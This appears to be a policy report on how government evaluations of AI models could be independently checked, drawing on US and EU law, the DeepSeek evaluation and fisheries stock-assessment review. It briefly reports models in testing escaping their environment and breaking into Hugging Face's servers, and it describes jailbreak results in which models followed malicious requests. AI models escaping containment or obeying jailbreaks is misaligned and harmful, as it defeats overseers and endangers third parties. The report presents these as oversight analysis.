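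If the company fixes a problem after the final report, the IVO retests. The company can also dispute the finding. Technical disputes go to a panel of one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation. The administrator of a common fund picks the panel and pays it from a protected reserve, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators can veto the work. Any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record.

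This panel is close to what supporters of outside review want. But a company has no reason to dispute a finding that its model is safe, so the panel alone would miss the same errors that the Commission's fining procedure misses. Two other provisions could catch some of them. The reserve can pay for replication when documented risks or evidence justify it. The oversight body also inspects some evaluations at random, along with high-consequence ones and ones that drew credible complaints, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' work. If the body finds a conclusion unsupported, the IVO must redo the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. Random inspection is probably the most valuable part of the design for government evaluations, because it doesn't depend on a complaint.

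Different readers get different reports. The company and the oversight body receive the full report and record, as does a regulator or court if the company has to correct something. Arbitrators and panels see the parts relevant to their dispute. A business that uses the model sees findings about its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous, aggregate results, and the public gets a statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limitations. For a government's held-out test, the developer's copy would have to leave out the questions, or the agency would have to pay for new ones.

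### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid repeating the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

Under this design, a law requires AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees in advance into a common fund. The fund's administrator sits inside the oversight body but has its own governance. Independent verification organizations bid for each job by submitting their evaluation plans, and a committee with fixed-term members oversees the selection. Cost counts only among bids that are good enough on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. The company can challenge the selection by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't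 pick a replacement.

The administrator pays the IVO for reaching agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or delivering evidence that others can inspect, provided it used certified staff and followed its plan. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and the administrator does not receive the findings. Companies still fund the IVO, but no company can pay it more, withhold payment or move its money to a more lenient evaluator. How much this helps depends on how strongly payment influences evaluators, which researchers have tested in experiments.

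In a government evaluation, the agency's money also needs to be kept separate from the choice of reviewer. The agency could pay a fixed share of each evaluation's budget into a similar fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the reviewer. One of the paper's precedents, the Health Effects Institute, already receives a regulator's money. It studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and its Research Committee and Review Committee work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

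### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a simpler plan with a similar aim. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits, so developers would no longer choose their own.

The federation argues for using private auditors on the grounds that Supreme Court decisions have put new constraints on the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. The federation also expects partisan influence on agencies to grow. If so, an agency will be less able to commission evaluations, or accept findings, that its political superiors would dislike,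 which strengthens the case for reviewers it does not choose.

However, the clearinghouse would be a federal body with power over the auditors, so political pressure could reach them through it. Its fees would also be voluntary, whereas Kalkar and colleagues make theirs compulsory. They warn that two voluntary models, Meta's Oversight Board and the garment industry's International Accord, depend on companies staying willing to take part. The clearinghouse would be easier to set up because it needs fewer new bodies, but a developer that disliked its assigned auditors could presumably leave.

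### What American laws and bills require

Several states passed laws on independent evaluators in 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Most of these laws deal with evaluators who assess developers, and none gives a reviewer the right to check an evaluation that a government ordered.

*SB 813*, which California passed in September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, 2026). An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the party it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, but an agency that wanted an outside reviewer could hire a designated one.

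From 2029, the second law bars unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI systems. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not judge work that they materially designed or built for the client. The EU's rules for experts have no specific provision on this conflict. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for ten years. A later reviewer would want those documents, but the auditor's report goes to the client. The state agency can demand information once somebody has reported a violation, but the law gives outside reviewers no similar power.

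Illinois went further with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. But the developer still picks the auditor, which both proposals would end. The audit covers the developer's conduct, so it would not cover a faulty government test.

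Connecticut's HB 5222 comes closest to an outside check on evaluators that a government picked. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme, ending in March 2031, in which would-be IVOs propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, metrics, target levels and data sources. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and IMRP, a policy institute at the state university, must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. However, IMRP could evaluate the programme as a whole without examining the data behind any individual finding.

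As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act would have IVOs assess very large frontier developers every six months under licences from the Commerce Department, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make CAISSI the main licensing body. Neither was law by early December. The June draft would put a reviewer of government evaluations in an awkward position, because an IVO that criticised DualChem would be criticising a test that its own licensing body helped shape.

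### Cost, delay and scarcity

Agencies can object that outside review is too expensive, but some reviews are cheap. SaferAI's review of AISI's methods cost DSIT about 1.3% as much as its biggest evaluation contract. Repeating a whole measurement costs far more, and a second uplift study might cost as much as the first, so nobody would do this for every evaluation. With random inspection, they don't have to. If a reviewer inspects each evaluation with a probability of one in five, a contractor that carries out five evaluations has a chance of

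$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

of facing at least one inspection. That is a good reason to keep the records of all five in order. It does not help if the one bad evaluation happens to escape, so the reviewer should also look at every evaluation that could have very serious consequences.

The standing bodies are harder to justify. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the oversight body, fund administrator, certification bodies and validation institutions either don't exist yet or lack a mandate for this work. They want companies to pay for the system, as drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. They would also let an existing organisation do the oversight. Even with these provisions, the system looks excessive for a country that orders ten AI evaluations a year. A small office with a list of reviewers and a protected budget might be enough.

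Overlapping rules could add to the cost. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they would create a state regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 is meant to limit the duplication by accepting, where practicable, audits prepared under substantially similar requirements.

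Delay is a more serious problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, and Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding applies only to the version tested. If an evaluation takes three weeks and its review takes six, the developer may have replaced the model before the reviewer finishes. Access disputes, the company's reply, retesting and the panel also take time.

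An agency can act on the contractor's result immediately and change its decision if the reviewer later finds a mistake. The reviewer can comment on the plan before testing starts, when mistakes are easiest to fix, and can often rerun the analysis within days of receiving the data, though repeating the measurement takes weeks. Even a late review is useful if the contractor plans to reuse the questions and grader on the next model. If the agency acts before the review is finished, a false alarm could keep a harmless model off the market for some weeks, and the developer would bear most of that loss.

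Qualified reviewers without ties are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and they worry that shared social circles and views about AI risk will weaken scrutiny. The pool is even smaller for reviews of a government's evaluation, because the reviewer must also be independent of the agency and its contractor. SecureBio would be an obvious choice to review a test of a model's biological skills, but it works for both the European Commission and the US government.

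One response is to disqualify reviewers who have specific ties. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. California's AB 1405 bars a client's former employees from an audit for 12 months if they had a material role in what is being audited. Many reviewers also don't need a background in AI. A statistician can check the margin of error, and a virologist with no ties to AI companies can regrade the answers.

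The fund would also pay for training and help new evaluators enter the field. To assess newcomers, Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, which test their staff's skills, and hiding the tests in routine work where feasible. An oversight body could give a reviewer a file with a known but undisclosed fault, such as a grader that is too generous, and see whether the reviewer finds it. This would measure the reviewer's ability to find faults, which a declaration of interests can't do. Such a system would take years to build because the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet. Until then, an agency with a test on a narrow subject such as radiological weapons might find no suitable reviewer.

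### Who oversees the oversight body

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, and that the fund publish an independent audit of its account every year. But they name no overseer for the oversight body's other decisions, such as which IVOs qualify and what information they may see. The oversight body could stand alone or belong to a regulatory agency. Placing it in an agency might work well enough for evaluations of companies. For government evaluations, an oversight body inside the commissioning agency would let that agency choose its own reviewer again.

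A sceptic could add that governments fund or appoint most oversight bodies, and that if the Federation of American Scientists is right about partisan influence, a new federal office may be no safer than an old one. Governments also grant security clearances, so they could keep an unwelcome reviewer away from a classified test without objecting to the appointment.

Supporters can reply that the reviewing body need not be perfectly independent, as long as it has no stake in the finding and its budget doesn't come from the agency under review. A legislature's audit office fits that description fairly well. A nonprofit could also fit it if it worked like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, regular reassessment and formal appeals. The nonprofit could also publish how many reviewers were refused clearance, which would make a pattern of refusals harder to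 hide.

A reviewer who is independent of the agency also needs a legal right to the records, and the contractor has to have kept them. Michigan's Auditor General was independent of the unemployment agency but could not get adequate data from it. An agency could meet the second condition without a new law by writing into each contract that the contractor must keep its item-level data and give them to a reviewer chosen by someone else.

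## The case for opening methods and data to the public and to the companies assessed

An agency could avoid the dispute over who should appoint the reviewer by letting people check an evaluation without being appointed. Supporters give two arguments for this. First, if an agency publishes its methods and data, anyone with the right skills can test them, including people whom no agency or oversight body would have thought to ask. Second, a company that loses business because of a finding has a stronger motive than anyone else to look for errors in it, so it should see the evidence.

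These arguments support different kinds of access. An agency can publish only what it is willing to show everyone, including people planning an attack and developers who might train on its questions. It can show a company's experts much more, because they can sign a confidentiality agreement.

### The halt to CAISSI's public reports

CAISSI, the US testing centre that helped to shape DualChem, published several evaluations under its former name, CAISI. In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre would apparently keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

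According to the Journal, the order came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to leave dangerous details out of a report, but a weaker one for withholding total scores, margins of error and a general description of the method. A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal no fuller explanation, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

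The halt may not have been total. A CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was online by mid-July, though the centre may have released it before the order. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described the centre as no longer publishing its research, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

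Some of the pressure for CAISI to resume publication came from the President's own party. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) quotes a letter in which the Republican senator argued that open findings help other researchers. Budd also credited CAISI with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. A government that cared mainly about this second benefit might publish evaluations that embarrass foreign companies and withhold those that embarrass domestic ones. The public would then get a skewed picture of which models are dangerous, even if every published number were correct.

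### A testing framework that only some companies have read

The executive order of 2 June asked for a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before release. The administration finished the framework around the start of August and has not published it.

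Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects the press reports. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which run on their developers' servers. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model in a high-security environment that logs access. But the framework apparently doesn't clearly define the capabilities or risks that bring a model under review. Without the text, an outsider who obtained a test result could not tell what the government would do about it.

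Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting on 4 August to go through the draft framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely absent from that meeting, and a coalition from left and right wants the text published. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

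The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms and the participants, and expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. As an example of the power the government has already used, it cites a June directive that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of two models, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

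The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reply of 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them. They gave four kinds of reason:

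- Disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the records.
- Most of the records identify "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model, and these names come from confidential customer lists.
- Legal privileges protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

The commercial reason is plausible for the customer lists. The case for withholding the framework, a seven-page document, looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. But in August an unnamed official reportedly treated the framework as unclassified, while adding that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" such documents "to everyone". The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have been mistaken. The privilege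 for deliberations mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, which fits a draft better than a finished text. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

Publishing a description of a procedure creates little risk that models will train on test questions, which is the usual reason for hiding a held-out test. Developers could still use the framework to prepare for a review, but those who would gain most from doing so have already read it.

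Protect Democracy contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to a security incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts. Readers therefore had two accounts to compare within about six weeks. However, OpenAI had invited both evaluators, and readers can check much less with a published analysis of transcripts than with the transcripts themselves.

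### What an outsider could check in the DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, is a good test of how much the public can check. CAISI did the work itself, but a contractor would have produced the same kinds of records.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers the models learned in training and run the models on their own computers. CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service.

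DeepSeek's models did worse than the US models in CAISI's evaluation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST (2025), the standards institute that houses the centre. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail it from a user's task. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

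Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the DeepSeek half of these measurements, but rerunning CAISI's own analysis requires its item-level data and code.

| Finding | What an outsider can do with the weights | What an exact rerun would require |
|---|---|---|
| 94% response rate under a jailbreak | Try a public jailbreak on R1-0528 with new requests | CAISI's requests, the exact jailbreak, every answer and grade |
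| 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Set similar traps for the model in new tasks | The tasks, the tools the model had, the result of each trial |
| Four times as many party narratives | Ask new political questions | The questions, the list of narratives, the grading rules |
| 35% lower cost for GPT-5 mini | Measure how much text DeepSeek's model generates per task | The prices and the usage record for each run |
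| Scores on public benchmarks | Ask the same questions | Prompts, settings, answers and grades |

The results for the US models are harder to check because only one of the four, gpt-oss, has open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic run GPT-5 and Opus 4 on their own servers and can change or retire them, while a downloaded copy of R1-0528 stays the same. A later reviewer could therefore confirm the 94% figure for R1-0528 but might be unable to confirm the 8% figure for the US models.

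Chance can't explain a gap that large. If CAISI had used only 50 requests for each group, the standard error of the 86-point difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{50}} \approx 0.051,$$

or about five points. The comparison itself is more open to criticism. An online service can have filters that are separate from the model. If CAISI tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 through such services, it may have compared bare DeepSeek models with American models plus their filters. An outsider could investigate this by running DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss side by side on the same computer.

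The jailbreak result may also matter less than it seems to, because a determined attacker might not need a jailbreak. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI pointed out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

Readers need both models' rates and the number of trials to know how stable the "12 times" figure is. Suppose the US models followed 3 malicious instructions in 100 trials and DeepSeek's followed 36. Three more failures by the US models would cut the ratio from 12 to 6, even with no change in DeepSeek's result.

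The political test depends most on judgement, because someone has to decide which narratives are misleading and which questions to ask. A US government body made those decisions about a rival country's products, and the US government would probably have welcomed a bad result. That is a good reason to let critics see the questions, though it doesn't make the result wrong. CAISI (2025) expanded the set of questions and narratives for another evaluation, published in December, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

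An outsider could therefore test the most alarming claim, that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, without CAISI's help. This makes the claim more credible even if few people try, because DeepSeek had a strong reason to publicise any failed attempt to reproduce it. But the new framework reportedly applies only to closed models, which outsiders can't download and keep, so the public depends much more on what the government publishes about them.

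### What a developer can see under the EU's rules

Unlike the public, the developer of a closed model can run any version of it, but the developer lacks the evaluator's evidence. Articles 7 to 9 of Regulation 2026/1755 determine how much of that evidence the developer gets from the European Commission when it faces a fine.

The developer can ask for the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. The Commission can give it as little as 21 days to reply in writing, and the reply can be no longer than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission need not consider anything that arrives after the deadline.

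The developer must give the Commission the names of its outside experts before they can read the unredacted file, and they may have to read some documents at the Commission's premises. The experts have one week to request a version of a document that can be shown to the developer, or to ask for more experts to join them, and the Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases. The developer's own engineers, who probably know the model best, may never see all the evidence against their company.

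In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can also provide redacted documents to avoid a disproportionate delay or burden. The exclusion for the Commission's internal documents also covers its correspondence and confidential information, and the same material from the scientific panel and several other public bodies. However, the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

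Under Article 9, the Commission can require suppliers to identify the secrets in each document, justify each claim of secrecy and provide a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the document as containing no secrets.

The regulation does not mention an evaluator's code or test questions, so whether the outside experts would see them has to be inferred. It depends first on what the evaluator gave the Commission. If the Commission received only a report, the item-level data would not be on its file, and a right to see the file would not give the experts access to them. If the evaluator also handed over the data, the experts would have a decent claim to see them, because the basic rule covers "all documents" on the file.

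The Commission could answer that the working papers are internal because the evaluator worked on its behalf. That argument would probably be stronger for an evaluator who sits on the scientific panel than for an outside company, since the exclusion names the panel. A contractor could also object that disclosure would ruin a test it sells to other customers.

Article 7 distinguishes documents from "source code or any other information" when it describes what a developer may send to the Commission, but Article 8 grants access only to documents. Under a narrow reading, the experts could read the evaluator's code but not run it. Only a court can settle whether that reading is correct.

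All these rights also come too late for some decisions. When the Commission uses its urgent power to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, it has not yet issued preliminary findings, so Article 8 gives the developer no access to the file. The developer could be losing sales every day because of an evaluation its experts have not read.

### Eisai v NICE

In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company should be able to run the economic model used to assess its drug or only read it. NICE, then called the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Eisai sold donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. NICE recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for mild and moderate disease in 2001, but restricted them to moderate disease in 2006. It relied on a model from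 academics at the University of Southampton that estimated the drugs' health benefits relative to their cost.

NICE gave the drug companies a read-only copy of the model. Eisai wanted a working copy so that it could change the assumptions and see how the results differed. If such a model underestimates the cost of full-time care, for example, a drug that delays the need for care will look like worse value than it is. A reader might notice the low figure in a read-only copy, but needs a working copy to find out quickly whether correcting it would change the recommendation.

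NICE argued that the model was confidential, that the companies could respond properly without a working copy, and that releasing one would make its appraisals slower and more expensive. The High Court rejected Eisai's complaint on this point in 2007, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2008. Lord Justice Richards, who gave the leading judgment, held that fairness required NICE to release the working copy, because the model's reliability was a central question and the refusal put the companies at a significant disadvantage in challenging it. He did not think NICE's reasons were strong enough to justify the refusal.

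NICE released the working model and considered the companies' comments, but in 2009 it kept the restriction. It recommended the drugs for mild disease again in 2011, after a new appraisal with more evidence and a new model. Eisai's victory in court therefore did not immediately get its drug to more patients. But by 2009 the companies had been able to use a working copy to challenge the model, a much tougher test than NICE's advice had faced in 2006.

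The case does not bind EU courts, and it concerned a public consultation, not a fine. An economic model is also easier to share than a held-out AI test, which becomes useless once a company has read it. The closest equivalent to the model in an AI evaluation is the code that turns answers into scores, together with the grade for every question. An agency could give a developer's experts a working copy of both and replace each question with a number. The experts could then look for double counting, change the weights or drop doubtful items, but they would need the questions themselves to find a wrong answer key.

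### Leaks, delay and unequal means

An agency can publish part of a test so that the public can judge the rest without seeing it. Suppose it publishes a random 60 of 600 questions, and outside specialists find mistakes in three of the answers. The best estimate is that 5% of the full answer key is wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The agency must choose the sample at random, because otherwise it could publish its 60 best questions, and it should stop using the published questions in the test.

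The agency can safely publish test questions on software engineering or general science, but not even one question that would help someone make a nerve agent. For tests of that kind, it can still publish the method, the number of questions, the margin of error and how often the human graders disagreed. It could also publish its analysis code, as fisheries agencies sometimes do for their stock assessments.

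Letting a developer's outside experts read the questions is risky. They are bound to secrecy, but the developer pays them and may later hire them. If one of them takes a job with the developer within three years of the investigation's end, the regulation requires them to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. It does not stop them from taking the job, and they may still remember the questions. An agency should probably replace the most valuable questions after such a case, and budget for this from the start.

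It is reasonable to worry that developers will use objections to stall, since they release new models so often. A developer might raise 40 minor objections in the hope that the old model will be obsolete before anyone has answered them. The EU's deadlines and page limit help prevent this, as does the Commission's power to act urgently while an argument continues. NICE's restriction stayed in place while Eisai went to court, so a finding can remain in force while it is being challenged.

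Governments can delay as well. The Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy it would need more than 20 days to answer its request because it had limited resources. It refused the request after 12 weeks, by which time developers could have released several new models.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies have far more money and expertise than the public, and use these only to challenge findings that hurt them. For example, 100 evaluations might include 10 false alarms and 10 false reassurances. If companies expose eight of the false alarms and the public exposes one of the false reassurances, errors fall from 20 to 11, but nine of those left make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators who expect companies to challenge every alarming result might also become more cautious about reporting one.

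Richards noted that NICE's refusal mainly affected drug companies, because few others were likely to need a working model. The public would probably make little use of an AI agency's code either, but a few users may be enough. Rival developers have a good reason to show that a model is less safe than the agency believes, and so do insurers that would have to pay for an accident. Both need access to evaluations that ended well for the model's developer, which the EU's rules on fines do not provide. An agency could provide it by publishing the same methods and non-dangerous data for every finished evaluation, whatever the result.

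## How fish stock assessments are made and reviewed

Fisheries regulators set legal limits on how many tonnes of each kind of fish boats may catch. Nobody can count the fish directly, so regulators base each limit on a stock assessment, which uses catch records, surveys and a population model to estimate how many fish there are and how many can be caught. The regulator's own scientists, or outside scientists it pays, usually build the model. Few of the people bound by the limit can follow the mathematics, and some of the catch records are confidential. A skipper who thinks the limit is too low, or a conservation group that thinks it is too high, is therefore in much the same position as someone who doubts a government's evaluation of an AI model.

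The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) is part of the Commerce Department, as is the government's AI testing centre. Regional councils draw up the catch limits, each advised by its own scientific and statistical committee. By law, a council can't set an annual catch limit above the level its committee recommends. A stock assessment can therefore constrain a regulator more than an AI evaluation usually does.

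Fisheries agencies have weaker reasons for secrecy than AI regulators do. Publishing this year's survey doesn't spoil next year's, and the results can't help anyone build a weapon. The agencies mainly have to protect fishers' business information, such as where a boat made its best catches.

### From a survey to a catch limit

Most assessments start with a survey. Every year a research ship tows a standard net, or runs an echo sounder, over the same area in the same way. The result is an index, a number that should rise and fall with the size of the stock. It is not itself the size of the stock, because the net misses some fish and the ship covers only part of the sea. Catchability is the number that links the two:

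$$I = qB,$$

where *I* is the index, *B* is the biomass (the total weight of the fish, in tonnes) and *q* is the catchability. An index of 100 means 200 tonnes of fish if catchability is 0.5, and 400 tonnes if it is 0.25. If the regulator lets boats take 20% of the stock, the limit is 40 tonnes in one case and 80 in the other. If catchability is really 0.5 and the scientists use 0.25, boats that stay within the limit will take 40% of the stock.

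Assessors can't work out catchability from a single survey, but catch records can help. Suppose the survey index is 100, boats then catch 40 tonnes, and the next survey gives an index of 80. If no fish died in any other way and no young fish joined the stock, then removing 40 tonnes lowered the index by 20 points. Catchability is therefore 0.5 index points per tonne, and the stock started at 200 tonnes.

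But fish also die of disease, old age and being eaten, which fisheries scientists call natural mortality. Suppose a share *m* of the original stock dies naturally between the two surveys. If the first index is *I*₀, the second is *I*₁ and the catch is *C*, the original biomass is

$$B = \frac{I_0\,C}{(1-m)\,I_0 - I_1}.$$

With the same two surveys and the same catch, the answer depends heavily on *m*:

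| Assumed natural mortality | Catchability | Original stock (tonnes) | Limit at 20% (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 200 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.375 | 267 | 53 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 400 | 80 |
| 15% | 0.125 | 800 | 160 |

Every row fits the data perfectly. Two scientists could use the same surveys and catch records, make no arithmetic mistakes, and recommend limits that differ by a factor of four. Someone who sees only the final figure of 80 tonnes, or who reruns the analysis with the same inputs, can't tell that the figure depends on a guess about natural mortality. A reviewer has to see the value of *m*, ask where it came from, and try other values.

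More years of data help only partly, because young fish join the stock every year and can offset natural deaths. Suppose fishing then stops for a year. If natural mortality is zero, the remaining 160 tonnes stay in the sea and the index stays at 80. If it is 10%, the remaining 320 tonnes shrink to 288 and the index falls to 72, but 32 tonnes of young fish would bring it back to 80. Real models therefore also use the ages of the fish, because a large group born in one year should appear in later samples as it ages and its numbers fall.

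The estimate also depends on accurate catch records, because the formula makes the stock proportional to the catch. If boats landed 40 tonnes but threw another 10 tonnes back dead without reporting them, a stock estimated at 200 tonnes was really 250, assuming no natural mortality. A reviewer could not detect this error from the total catch alone.

The assessment of walleye pollock in the Gulf of Alaska faces these problems. Boats catch about 130,000 tonnes of this stock a year, worth around $35 million, according to NMFS's *Performance Work Statement*, a contract document for a 2024 review. Scientists fit the model to four surveys. Between 2016 and 2019 the acoustic surveys and the bottom-trawl survey moved in different directions, and the model couldn't fit both. One of the surveys counts fish that gather in Shelikof Strait before spawning, so its catchability may depend on whether the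 ship arrives at the right time, and researchers had proposed a way to include this in the model. Fish of a given age also weighed about half as much in 2020 as in 2010, so applying the 2010 weights to the 2020 fish would have roughly doubled the estimated tonnage.

### The American rules on scientific review

National Standard 2 of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, requires conservation measures to rest on the "best scientific information available". The act also requires the Secretary of Commerce to write guidelines explaining this standard, but the guidelines don't have the force of law.

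The guidelines are nevertheless more specific about the work itself than the EU's rules for AI experts or the American purchasing rules. eCFR's *National Standard 2* (2023), from the government's online edition of federal regulations, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means that the scientists document their data and procedures in enough detail for other people to reproduce the analysis, which is also the detail outside reviewers need to do a thorough job. Validation means testing whether a method does what it should. Scientists should run the model on simulated data from an invented population of known size and see how close its estimate comes. An AI evaluator could similarly give an automatic grader answers whose correct grades are already known. The pollock scientists could not learn the true natural mortality through validation, however, because the person who invents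 the population also chooses its death rate.

Reviewers must have had no part in producing the work and must not have a conflict of interest, which can arise from their investments, employers, consulting, grants or contracts. If the subject is so specialised that a conflict is unavoidable, the agency can make an exception but must disclose it promptly and publicly. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also rotate so that the same person doesn't keep reviewing the same assessment, and they should be more independent when the work is new or controversial.

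The agency must write the reviewers' instructions, called the terms of reference, before anyone chooses the reviewers, and can't change the instructions during the review. This prevents it from dropping an awkward question once it knows who will answer. It can't use the instructions to ask reviewers how cautious the policy should be or where to set the catch limit. Panel meetings are open to the public, with at least 14 days' notice. Background documents, reports and reviewers' names and employers should all be public, apart from information that the act protects. If a council's scientific committee disagrees with the reviewers, it has to publish its reasons.

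An update that adds a year of data to an accepted model needs less review than a new model. The guidelines warn against delaying mandatory action because the science is incomplete, and AI regulators have the same concern about speed. When there is no time or money for a formal review, the guidelines call for as much transparency as possible instead.

NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2-Scientific Information; Regional Peer Review Processes* (2016) describes five regional review processes that the service and the councils run. In the Southeast, separate workshops deal with the data, the assessment and the final review, all open to the public. In the Northeast, a panel reviews each major assessment. The chair typically comes from a council's scientific committee, and the Center for Independent Experts chooses the other members.

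In Alaska, the agencies that wrote the assessments review them internally, and then a team of scientists and the council's scientific committee review them again. The committee's chair avoids giving members work by people in their own chain of command, which suggests that some members work for the agencies under review. Reviewers from the Center for Independent Experts follow a separate schedule, with the aim of covering every assessment once in five years. In the Pacific Islands, these reviewers mostly look at new methods.

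These five arrangements differ a good deal in how independent the reviewers are of the agency, but the service helps write the terms of reference in all of them.

### The Center for Independent Experts

The Center for Independent Experts dates from 1998, and a private contractor runs it for the fisheries service. When part of the service wants a review, it sends the service's Office of Science and Technology a list of questions and a description of the expertise it needs. The centre then finds the reviewers, often outside the US, according to *CIE Peer Reviews*, a page on the service's website. About 70% of the expertise the centre supplies is in stock assessment, and most of the rest is in protected species.

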